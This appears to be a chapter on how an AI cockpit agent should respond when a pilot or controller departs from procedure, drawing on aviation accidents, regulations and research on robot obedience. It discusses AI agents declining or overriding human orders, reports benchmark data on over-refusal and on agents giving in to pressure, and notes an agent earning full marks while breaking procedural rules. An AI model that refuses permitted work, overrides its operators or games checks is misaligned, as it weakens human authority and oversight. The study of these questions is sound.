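An agent that has recognised a departure from the procedure and has some idea of the reason must still choose a response, and it has more options than obeying or refusing.

| Response | Cockpit example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The pilot chooses another permitted autopilot mode and the agent flies it | The agent may carry out a mistake that looked like a choice |
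| Comply and flag the deviation | The pilot postpones a check, and the agent keeps it open on the checklist | A busy crew may ignore the flag |
| Ask | The agent points out that the controller cleared 5,000 feet and the pilot has set 4,000 | Asking takes time, and the answer may be wrong |
| Decline with a reason | The agent will not extend the flaps because the aircraft is above their maximum speed | The agent may have misread the situation |
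| Take protective action | The agent levels off at the cleared altitude while it waits for an answer | The pilot may not expect the aircraft to do this |

An agent that refuses an instruction needs to give a reason, because the operator may be able to supply a fact the agent lacks. Similarly, a flight crew that can't accept a controller's clearance answers "unable" and explains why if there is time.

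How an agent can decline also depends on who moves the control. If the agent operates the flaps, it can decline by leaving them where they are. If the pilot moves the flap lever, the agent can only object, unless its designers have given it a way to block or reverse the movement. Declining also has consequences. If the agent declines an instruction to turn, the aircraft keeps flying towards whatever the pilot wanted to avoid.

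### What the choice depends on

The first consideration is how much harm the agent would do by obeying a mistaken instruction, which depends on how severe the result would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A pilot can correct a wrong altitude setting in seconds if the aircraft is still 2,000 feet from that altitude, but nobody could close SpaceShipTwo's feather locks again once the tail had begun to rise.

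Whether an agent can ask before acting depends on how much time it has. In the earlier example of the wrong altitude setting, the agent had time to ask at 7,000 feet, but at 5,500 feet it would have to level off first and ask afterwards.

The operator may also know something the agent can't sense, such as a smell of smoke or the fuel leak that people saw on Qantas 32. A controller knows about traffic that doesn't appear on the aircraft's displays. But each operator knows more than the agent about only some subjects. A controller who orders a descent probably knows more than the agent about nearby aircraft but less about the engines of the aircraft the agent is flying.

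Finally, the agent has to consider how reliable its own reading of the situation is. Two gauges that draw on the same sensor provide only one piece of evidence, and a language model's confident explanation may not be evidence at all. Designers who want to use the agent's stated confidence need to test it against outcomes. When the agent states 90 percent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten.

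### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. The numbers below are invented, and the costs have no particular unit. Let p be the probability that the operator is right:

expected cost of complying = (1 − p) × cost of wrongly complying

expected cost of refusing = p × cost of wrongly refusing

Suppose the operator is right with probability 0.9. Wrongly complying costs 100, wrongly refusing costs 5, and asking costs 1 and always settles the matter. The second and third rows each change one of these numbers:

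| Situation | Comply | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as given | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 1 | Ask |
| Wrongly complying costs only 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 4.5 | 1 | Comply |
| Asking costs 20 because time is short | 10 | 4.5 | 20 | Refuse |

In the third row, the agent refuses an operator who is probably right, because the loss from complying when the operator is wrong is 100, compared with 5 for refusing when the operator is right. Complying has a lower expected loss than refusing only when the operator is more than about 95 percent likely to be right (100 ÷ 105). In the first row, asking has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 20 and 99 percent, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate.

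The assumption that asking settles the matter is the weakest. A pilot who has misread an instrument may sincerely confirm the wrong instruction. If mistaken operators correct themselves only half the time when asked, and the agent then does what they say, asking costs:

1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 6

Refusing now has the lower expected loss, at 4.5. But if the agent's question mentions the reading the pilot has overlooked, and nine in ten mistaken pilots then correct themselves, the expected loss from asking falls to 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. "The controller cleared 5,000 feet. Did you mean 4,000?" is therefore a better question than "Are you sure?", because it gives the pilot something to check.

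The sum also treats each input separately. An agent that asks about every small departure teaches its crew to answer yes without thinking, which makes its later questions less useful. An unnecessary refusal may lead the crew to switch the agent off. The sum also has no term for authority, so it can be used to estimate which response would turn out best, but not to determine whether the operator had the right to make the decision regardless.

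### How a monitoring pilot objects

The pilot monitoring faces a similar choice whenever the pilot flying departs from the procedure, and airlines teach crews to object in stages. One scheme, PACE, by the psychologist and former airline captain Robert Besco, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. A first officer might first ask which altitude the captain is aiming for, then point out that the aircraft is below it, then say that the descent is unsafe and they need to climb. If that fails, the first officer gives an unmistakable warning and, at many airlines, takes control.

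Under the two-challenge rule, if the pilot flying doesn't respond appropriately to two challenges, the pilot monitoring assumes that the pilot flying is incapacitated and takes over. In one form of the rule, one unanswered challenge is enough if the aircraft has already departed significantly from its procedure or flight path.

The rule was a response to a problem that Harper, Kidera and Cullen demonstrated in a 1971 simulator study. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the approach, staying upright in their seats but no longer flying properly. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because nobody took over in time. A fixed limit helps a first officer who might otherwise keep waiting for the captain to react.

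Crews often make no challenge at all. In a 1994 review of 37 major US airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part, the NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge in 31. Accidents are a biased sample, because a successful challenge usually prevents the accident. But Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) found a similar weakness on ordinary flights. Observers on 60 airline flights recorded 899 deviations, and crews caught fewer than one in five. Most of the deviations did no harm, and the count doesn't show how many the other pilot noticed but chose not to raise.

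There are fewer figures on how often pilots heed a challenge, but a mild one is easy to dismiss. During Air Florida Flight 90's takeoff from Washington in 1982, ice made the engine instruments overstate power. The first officer, who was flying, said several times that something did not look right. The captain replied that it was fine, the first officer half agreed, and the aircraft crashed into a bridge over the Potomac. The first officer never said "reject the takeoff", so the captain only had to respond to an expression of doubt.

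An agent could copy the graded wording. It doesn't risk its career by challenging a captain, and a program can make the second challenge as reliably as the first. The takeover part of the rule transfers less well because it tests for incapacity. A captain who answers, "I know, the fire's out," has responded, so the agent can't treat the disagreement as a sign of incapacity. The stages also take time, perhaps ten seconds for two challenges and their replies.

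### When inferring beats obeying

A more ambitious agent would treat an order as evidence of what the operator wants, then do whatever best achieves it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this works better than simple obedience. In its model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. At each step, the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it.

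The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as fuel used or time saved. The person knows the weights and the robot has to infer them from the orders. People don't always give the best order, so the model makes better orders more likely without making them certain:

probability of an order ∝ e^(value of the order / β)

A person with a larger β is less reliable. When β = 2, someone choosing between actions worth 2 and 0 orders the better one about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent when β = 0.5.

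The researchers define the "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value the robot gains over following the order:

advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

A robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action given everything it has inferred provably never does worse, on average, than one that follows every order. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. In the long run it can gain most when the person is unreliable, but it also learns more slowly from such a person because each order carries less information. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

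All of this depends on the agent considering the right features. Suppose a captain orders a descent to smoother air. The smoother ride is worth 5 and the extra fuel costs 2, so descending gains 3. An agent that accounts for fuel but not turbulence calculates a loss of 2 and stays at its present altitude, which is worse than obeying. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than obedient ones. They therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

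They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The method uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. After a new operator's first order, a robot using this estimate will agree with the order if any set of weights would make it best. In the test, the robot obeyed ten orders regardless and counted how often the estimate from each order alone agreed with that order. A robot with a good model should agree nearly every time, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. This version did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

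The model leaves out many of the difficulties of a real cockpit. In most of the analysis each step is independent of the last, whereas shutting down an engine changes every later decision. The robot learns only from orders and cannot ask questions. The simulated people also made random errors, which cancel out over many orders. A pilot who has misread which engine failed repeats the same error, and an agent that inferred the pilot's wishes from those orders could conclude that the pilot wanted to shut down the working engine. The ten-order trial period would be unacceptable if one of those orders could destroy the aircraft, so designers would have to run it in a simulator.

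Inference seems better suited to preferences, such as how a captain weighs comfort against fuel, than to safety limits. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because models of what people want are almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

A guide dog refuses its handler's "forward" command if a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) applies the idea to machines at different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a program that only supports a person can correct an ambiguous instruction, as autocorrect does. An agent with occasional autonomy can ignore an input, as the guide dog does. An agent with limited autonomy can take back control from the person. A fully autonomous agent receives no step-by-step instructions, so disobedience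 would mean rejecting its whole mission.

These levels separate powers that a designer might otherwise grant together. An agent may be good enough to decline to open the vents but not good enough to take control of the aircraft from the pilot. However, the levels don't specify when disobedience is right, and the guide dog comparison makes an agent's disobedience look easier to justify than it is. The dog can see the car and its blind handler can't, so there is little doubt about which of them knows more, whereas a pilot and an agent each have information that the other lacks.

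*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) makes the idea more exact by modeling a leader who chooses actions and a follower who has better information about hazards and decides whether to go along. The follower's best strategy is to accept every action that does not harm the leader. The pair can then reach the goal if a safe path exists, and the follower still prevents harm if none does. The strategy is attractive because it is so limited that the follower never overrides an order merely because it has a more efficient idea.

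Deciding what counts as harmful is difficult. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* acknowledges that in real settings safe and harmful actions change over time, and that a follower that makes mistakes could obey a harmful order. It could also refuse a safe one. If an agent wrongly believes that a runway is too short, the rule requires it to refuse the landing, even if the aircraft is leaking fuel. A rule against harming the leader also doesn't cover a choice between two harms, or harm to passengers and people on the ground.

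### Whether language agents decline when they should

Researchers have measured this choice better in customer service than in the cockpit. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language agents follow standard operating procedures in seven settings, including banking and healthcare. The agents have 167 software tools and face more than 900 test cases. In each case, the agent must check whether a request meets the stated conditions, then carry it out if it does and decline if it doesn't.

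*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version. An applicant for a driving test, for example, must be old enough, be eligible and ask for a valid time slot. The researchers varied which conditions held, so that nearly identical requests called for different answers. Some actions had a single condition, while others required all of several conditions, any one of several, or checks in a fixed order. Ordinary program code applied the same rules in parallel to supply the correct result. An agent that guessed correctly without making the required checks still failed.

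That early version had 663 tasks in five settings. Of the seven models tested in all five, GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the tasks and the other six passed less than half. The researchers then had another language model play a user who kept pressing for a forbidden action. On the healthcare tasks in this comparison, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 81.7 to 53.0 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51.2 to 25.6 percent.

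These models are now old, and comparable results for current ones under the same pressure are hard to find, but the weakness still matters for design. A captain who repeats an order probably means it, but the repetition is much weaker evidence that the order is right. Unless the captain adds a new fact, the agent has learned little about the fire or the engine.

The later version of the benchmark is harder to pass. *ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) lists five conditions: the agent must use the tools without error, break no constraints, leave the database in the correct final state, complete all the required earlier checks, and make the right decision about the requested action. The paper quotes published pass rates on the banking tasks of 33.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 59.0 percent for GPT-4o and 76.9 percent for o4-mini-high, a model that reasons at length before acting.

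A single pass rate hides the difference between an agent that obeys too readily and one that refuses too readily. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) separate the two in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, which has the most recent SOPBench results, from September. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, on 40 tasks in each of the seven settings and compared four arrangements:

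| Arrangement | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the written rules | 91% | 32% |
| Model with the rules in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each action | 24% | 98% |
| Program checks each action against the rules | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the model's instructions made it much safer but also made it refuse or fail to complete more than a third of legitimate requests. Its completion rate for permitted tasks fell as the number of conditions grew, from 87 percent for tasks with the fewest conditions to 18 percent for those with ten or more. A second model acting as judge blocked almost everything.

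The costs from the illustration help to compare these arrangements. Suppose 90 percent of requests are proper, every failure on a proper request costs 5, and every forbidden action that gets through costs 100. Per request, the model with written rules then costs:

0.9 × 0.36 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.06 × 100 ≈ 2.2

The second-model judge has a penalty of about 3.6, although it blocks more of the forbidden requests, and the program has a penalty of about 0.65. If the penalty for a forbidden action is 1,000 instead, the judge does better than the written rules, at 5.4 against 7.6. The tolerable amount of unnecessary refusal therefore depends on how bad the forbidden action is.

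The program's result is impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers built its rules from the benchmark's own published procedures, and software could supply the facts it needed. In an aircraft, some facts aren't in any database, such as whether a fire behind an instrument panel is out. Two of the three researchers also belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software the program is based on. Still, with a weaker model, the program's rules blocked 98 percent of forbidden requests, while the model itself blocked only 45 percent when it had the rules in its instructions. This supports having a program check the conditions it can, and having the language model explain the refusal or ask for a missing fact.

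The explanation matters because a refusal need not end the task. On the healthcare tasks, Xiao and colleagues found that some permitted requests failed because the model didn't try again after a message that the program had blocked its action, although it was free to do so. A cockpit agent that didn't retry might leave the vents closed long after the fire was out.

### Permission and process

Customer service tests also show why an instruction from the right person isn't enough. A bank customer can authorise a transfer, and the agent can still make a mistake by sending the money without confirming the account number. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies unauthorised actions and procedural failures separately. An agent breaks a "goal constraint" if it does something the user never authorised. The paper's example is an agent that books a hotel when the user only asked it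 to compare hotels. An agent breaks a "procedural constraint" if the action was authorised and feasible but the agent skipped a required check, confirmation or step in the sequence.

A captain's order to open the vents gives an agent permission, but the agent still needs to know whether anyone has confirmed that the fire is out. An agent that opens the vents after a proper check has followed the process, but it lacked permission if the captain had told it to leave them alone. An agent that combines permission and the safety check into one test of whether an action is "allowed" will tend to accept a senior person's order in place of the check.

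An agent can fail in either way and still get a good result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline customer service test in which an agent could earn full marks even if it broke important procedural rules.

Finding the mistake afterwards is hard too. HINTBench tests how well models find unsafe behaviour in 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at judging whether a record was unsafe, but only 36 at locating the unsafe steps and identifying the exact type of failure, even though locations within three steps of the right place counted. Most of the records are synthetic, and because they cover only completed runs, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model could intervene in time. Still, the gap suggests that an airline could more safely use such a model to pick out flights for review than to decide which action in a flight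 was wrong.

### Three inputs from the cockpit

If the captain of a Cessna 172S tells the agent to open the vents while the fire warning is lit, the agent should keep them closed, report what it can see and ask: "Fire warning is still on and the standby battery is armed. Is the fire out?" Asking takes only a few seconds, while outside air could feed the fire, and closing the vents again might not undo the damage. Mentioning the battery could also reveal a missed step, as it would have in DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed run.

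If the captain answers that they have checked and the fire is out, the agent should open the vents and keep reporting that the warning is lit. If the captain only repeats the order, the agent should decline and explain what evidence would change its response, though the captain may still have the authority to overrule it. The decision is hardest if the captain answers that the smoke is too thick to see the instruments. A pilot who can't see or breathe may not be able to land, so there is a good case for the agent to warn briefly about the fire and then open the vents. But opening them breaks the fire procedure, so the manufacturer and the airline should decide this case in advance instead of leaving it to the agent.

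Suppose an airliner has lost both engines, and the captain orders the agent to start the auxiliary power unit ten steps before its place in the checklist. The captain of US Airways 1549 started the unit early himself in a similar situation. The agent should check for an obvious obstacle, such as a fire warning from the unit, and then start it at once. Asking first would do more harm than good, because a delay could lead to a loss of electrical power, while an unnecessary early start would use only a little fuel and attention. The agent should also mark the later step as done, so that nobody repeats it, and return to the step the crew had reached.

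If the early start were the agent's own idea, the agent might need permission, because the captain wouldn't have asked for it and the checklist authorises it only later. The airline could approve such steps in advance, or the agent could propose the start and wait for a one-word answer.

The third input is an order to shut down an engine that the agent assesses as healthy. In cruise, with both engines running, the agent has time to ask why. The pilot may have felt a vibration or heard from the cabin crew that flames are coming from the engine. The pilots can first reduce the engine to idle, which is reversible, and see whether the vibration stops. If they then agree on which engine has the problem and confirm the order after seeing the agent's assessment, the agent should comply and record its disagreement.

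The same order could be fatal shortly after takeoff if the other engine is already lost. Suppose, again only for illustration, that wrongly shutting down the last engine does 1,000 units of harm and wrongly leaving a burning engine running does 200. Refusing then does less expected harm unless the pilot is more than about 83 percent likely to be right (1,000 ÷ 1,200). A fire warning on that engine, or a report of flames, could raise the probability above that level. In a case like TransAsia 235, where the instruments showed that the other propeller had feathered, the probability would be far lower. The agent should keep the engine running and tell the pilot so in words that help locate the mistake: "Left engine is healthy. Right propeller is feathered."

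## Who has the last word when pilot and machine disagree

If the pilot orders an engine shut down and an agent keeps it running, the agent has overruled the pilot, at least for the moment. US law gives the last word to the pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules makes this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations).

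On an ordinary flight, that authority has limits. Section 91.9 forbids anyone to operate an aircraft outside the limitations in its approved handbook, such as the maximum speed for extending the flaps. Section 91.123 forbids a pilot to deviate from a controller's clearance without getting an amended one, except in an emergency or in response to a collision-avoidance system. In an emergency that requires immediate action, section 91.3 lets the pilot break either rule, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must report the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. The FAA's *AIM* (2015), its official guide for pilots, adds that a pilot who deviates from a clearance in an emergency must tell air traffic control as soon as possible and get an amended clearance.

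Section 91.9 covers limitations but doesn't mention procedures. A private pilot who opened a Cessna's vents during a fire would be making a dangerous mistake but probably wouldn't be exceeding an operating limitation. Airline crews have less freedom because US rules require them to follow their approved check procedures, although a captain may also depart from those in an emergency. In Europe, even the pilot of a private light aircraft must ensure that the crew follows all operational procedures and checklists, according to the UK CAA's *NCO.GEN.105 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, the British copy of the European rule.

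The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) also gives the pilot in command final authority, but it sets a different test for breaking a rule. Under *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the UK CAA's copy of the provision, pilots may depart from the rules only when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", whether or not there is an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot is also responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", and so remains responsible when software flies the aircraft.

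### Could an agent hold the emergency power?

Under present US definitions, software could not be the pilot in command. The pilot in command must be a person who has final authority over the flight and holds the right pilot's ratings, and a "person" can be an individual, a company or a government body. The same applies when the pilot is not on board. The US rule for small drones, the eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, lets the remote pilot in command deviate from the rules in an emergency.

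An agent can carry out emergency actions that people have approved in advance. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, takes over a light aircraft when its pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio and lands. Its designers and the FAA decided beforehand what it may do and when, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off.

The emergency power in section 91.3 is much broader, because it covers any rule in that part of the regulations. To use it properly, an agent would have to establish that there is an emergency, that it requires immediate action, and that the deviation goes no further than necessary. Software could make the first two judgments for many known failures. The third depends on what else would have worked. For example, an agent that opened a Cessna's vents to clear thick smoke would have to judge whether opening them for ten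 seconds would be enough.

An agent could probably write a more accurate report afterwards than a pilot, since it can log every reading and every alternative it considered. But a report is useful partly because someone has to answer for it. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, while suspending an agent would mainly affect the company that built it and the airline that uses it.

In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm over a city as its communications fail and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard software, a remote operator or air traffic control might each have a claim to decide. Yi proposes that regulators sort decisions in advance into those the software may take alone, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions the software may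 take at once and people review later. No regulator has adopted this proposal. Yi's best argument is that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. A supervisor with four seconds to stop a bad manoeuvre over a failing radio link would be in that position.

### Überlingen: when the rule was unclear

Aviation has already had to decide whether pilots should follow a machine or a controller when the two disagree. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (ACAS, commonly in the form called TCAS) that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Each instruction is called a resolution advisory.

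On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two stations alone, with the main telephone lines down for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late. The German accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

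| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both collision-avoidance systems warned of traffic |
| 43 s | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | The systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew acknowledged it |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on an advisory |
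| 8 s | The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collided at about 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either plane's advisory and apparently missed the Boeing crew's report.

Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,110 feet when it hit the Boeing, so if the Boeing had ignored its system and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below:

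| The Tupolev follows | The Boeing follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Its collision-avoidance system | Its collision-avoidance system | One climbs, the other descends, and they pass safely |
| The controller | The controller, who had given it no new instruction | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| The controller | Its collision-avoidance system | Both descend and collide |

A crew therefore needs to know which instruction the other crew will follow, but the guidance did not make this clear enough. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter to its member states that it had told pilots in its 1997 training objectives to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But the BFU found the rules of ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated obeying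 controllers as a main defence against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other an advisory. A violent avoidance manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

The European rule in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Once a pilot reports an advisory, ICAO's procedures also forbid the controller to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, favours trusting the aircraft's system first because a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately.

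The system's advisories take priority over a controller's instructions, but pilots may decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves them responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. However, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warns in a bulletin that some manuals could lead crews to think they may also disregard an advisory because of what they see outside. The aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Eurocontrol advises crews who receive a climb advisory at their aircraft's maximum altitude to climb at least a little, and never to descend instead.

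An agent that flies the aircraft needs the same order of priority, since a controller's clearance would otherwise look more authoritative than an advisory. Some Airbus autopilots already follow advisories without waiting for the pilot. The agent also has to tell the controller what it is doing, because a controller who doesn't know about an advisory can keep giving instructions that conflict with it.

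### Airbus and Boeing: hard and soft limits

A pilot may have final legal authority over an aircraft and still be unable to make it perform a particular maneuver. On modern airliners, computers interpret the pilot's control movements before moving the control surfaces. They can also limit how steeply the aircraft banks, how fast it flies and how close it comes to a stall. Engineers call this flight envelope protection.

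On an Airbus A320 with its systems working normally, the pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees, even by holding the stick fully to one side. With the flaps up, the pilot also can't pull more than 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. If enough sensors or computers fail, the system switches to a mode with fewer protections. The Boeing 777 has softer limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

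The Airbus design makes it safe to react quickly and strongly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb the aircraft can manage, without judging how close it is to a stall. The captain of US Airways 1549 held the stick fully back in the last 50 feet before the aircraft hit the Hudson. The NTSB found that the protections let him do this without risking a stall, but also weakened his input somewhat, so the nose did not rise quite as far as the aerodynamics allowed.

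Boeing's design allows for emergencies that its engineers did not foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and recovered after diving about 30,000 feet. The aircraft pulled around 5 g and landed with a damaged tail. If a computer had limited the crew to 2.5 g, as on an A320, the aircraft might have hit the sea. But a limit on bank angle could have prevented the dive, which began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power.

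A hard limit is most dangerous when its sensors are wrong. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze in the same position. The flight computers rejected the correct reading because it disagreed with the other two, and calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could stop the descent only by holding the stick back. They consulted the airline's engineers, then switched off one of the units supplying the air data, which put the flight controls into a mode without this protection.

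A limiter may engage when it is not wanted, even if its readings are correct. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A* concerns an angle-of-attack limiter on Embraer's newer jets that could engage in certain vertical gusts, as it had in one flight. The FAA addressed this partly by ordering a change to the aircraft's handbook that placed another limitation on the pilots.

### Ground-collision avoidance: taking over late

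Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or become disoriented and fly into the ground. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that takes control in such cases. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, then gives control back to the pilot.

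Its developers at the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin set three priorities in a fixed order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that pulled up unexpectedly during a low attack run could itself cause an accident, and a pilot who expected it to interfere would switch it off. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would normally have begun to recover. The margin calculation for runtime assurance also applies here, but the designers chose the latest takeover that still prevents a crash, instead of an earlier one that leaves extra room.

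The pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the stick. This is a compromise, because a disoriented pilot might cancel a manoeuvre that is saving the aircraft. But an unconscious pilot can't cancel it, and the switch protects a conscious pilot against errors in the map or the navigation.

The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a recorded case from 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his aircraft dived. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called for him to recover, and the system began to pull the aircraft out of the dive as he regained consciousness. Each save is strong evidence because the recording shows where the aircraft was heading, but the number of saves doesn't show how many unwanted activations there were.

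Avoiding a collision with the ground is unusually well suited to automation. A pilot almost never wants to fly into the ground, so the system hardly needs to work out the pilot's intentions, and a single manoeuvre works in nearly every case. With an order to shut down an engine, the system would need to work out what the pilot intends, and no single response works in nearly every case.

### Warsaw and Dubai: controls that did nothing

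On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew of the A320 had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than usual and banked slightly into an expected crosswind. But the wind had shifted to a strong tailwind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones did not touch down until about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

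During those nine seconds, the crew could not use two of their main means of slowing down. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to push the aircraft onto its wheels, would extend only if there was enough weight on both main landing gears or the wheels were turning fast. The weight was on one side, and the wheels were skimming over the water without spinning up. The engines' thrust reversers would work only with weight on both sides. The wheel brakes also took effect late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died.

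The logic was meant to prevent thrust reversers from deploying in flight, as happened in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. But the A320's designers had used weight on both landing gears as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and in Warsaw it landed without meeting that condition. The pilots could see and feel the runway but had no way to give the computers that information. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind. They also found that the design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the manual gave the crew too little information about how much farther the aircraft might roll.

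On 3 August 2016, Emirates Flight 521, a Boeing 777, floated along the runway at Dubai in a shifting wind and touched down late. An automatic voice announced a long landing, and the captain decided to go around. The crew pressed the go-around switch, which in the air makes the automatic throttle advance the engines to high power. It had no effect, because the switch is disabled after touchdown so that an accidental press can't send the aircraft speeding down the runway.

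The captain pressed the switch and raised the nose, and the 777 lifted off again with its engines at idle. The crew retracted the landing gear. The aircraft climbed to about 85 feet, lost speed and began to sink. About three seconds before it hit the runway, the crew pushed the thrust levers forward by hand, too late for the engines to respond. All 300 people on board escaped, but a firefighter died when the aircraft exploded.

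Unlike the Warsaw crew, the pilots could have overridden the automation at any time, by moving the levers themselves, but they had no clear sign that they needed to. A display showed the mode of the automatic throttle, and the levers had not moved, but nothing alerted them that the switch had had no effect. The investigators from the United Arab Emirates found that the crew had relied on the automation without checking the thrust, and that training had not prepared them for a go-around in which the switch was inhibited. In every go-around they had practised, pressing the switch had increased the thrust.

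### The 737 MAX: one sensor against two pilots

The computers in Warsaw and Dubai withheld something the crew had asked for, whereas software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved a control without a command from the crew. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tend to raise the nose when it is already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to push the nose down. If the angle of attack seemed too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

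On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. Indonesian investigators reported that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after takeoff from Jakarta. The captain could counter it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

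Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It expected crews to recognise the movement as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and switch off the electric motor that turns it. The evening before Flight 610, a different crew on the same aircraft did this at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. On Flight 610, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, so the crew had several apparent problems at once. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

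By the time another MAX crashed in March 2019, pilots knew about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised. This disconnected MCAS as intended, but it also removed the power they needed to reverse what MCAS had done. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser prevented them from turning it back with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor on again to help move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

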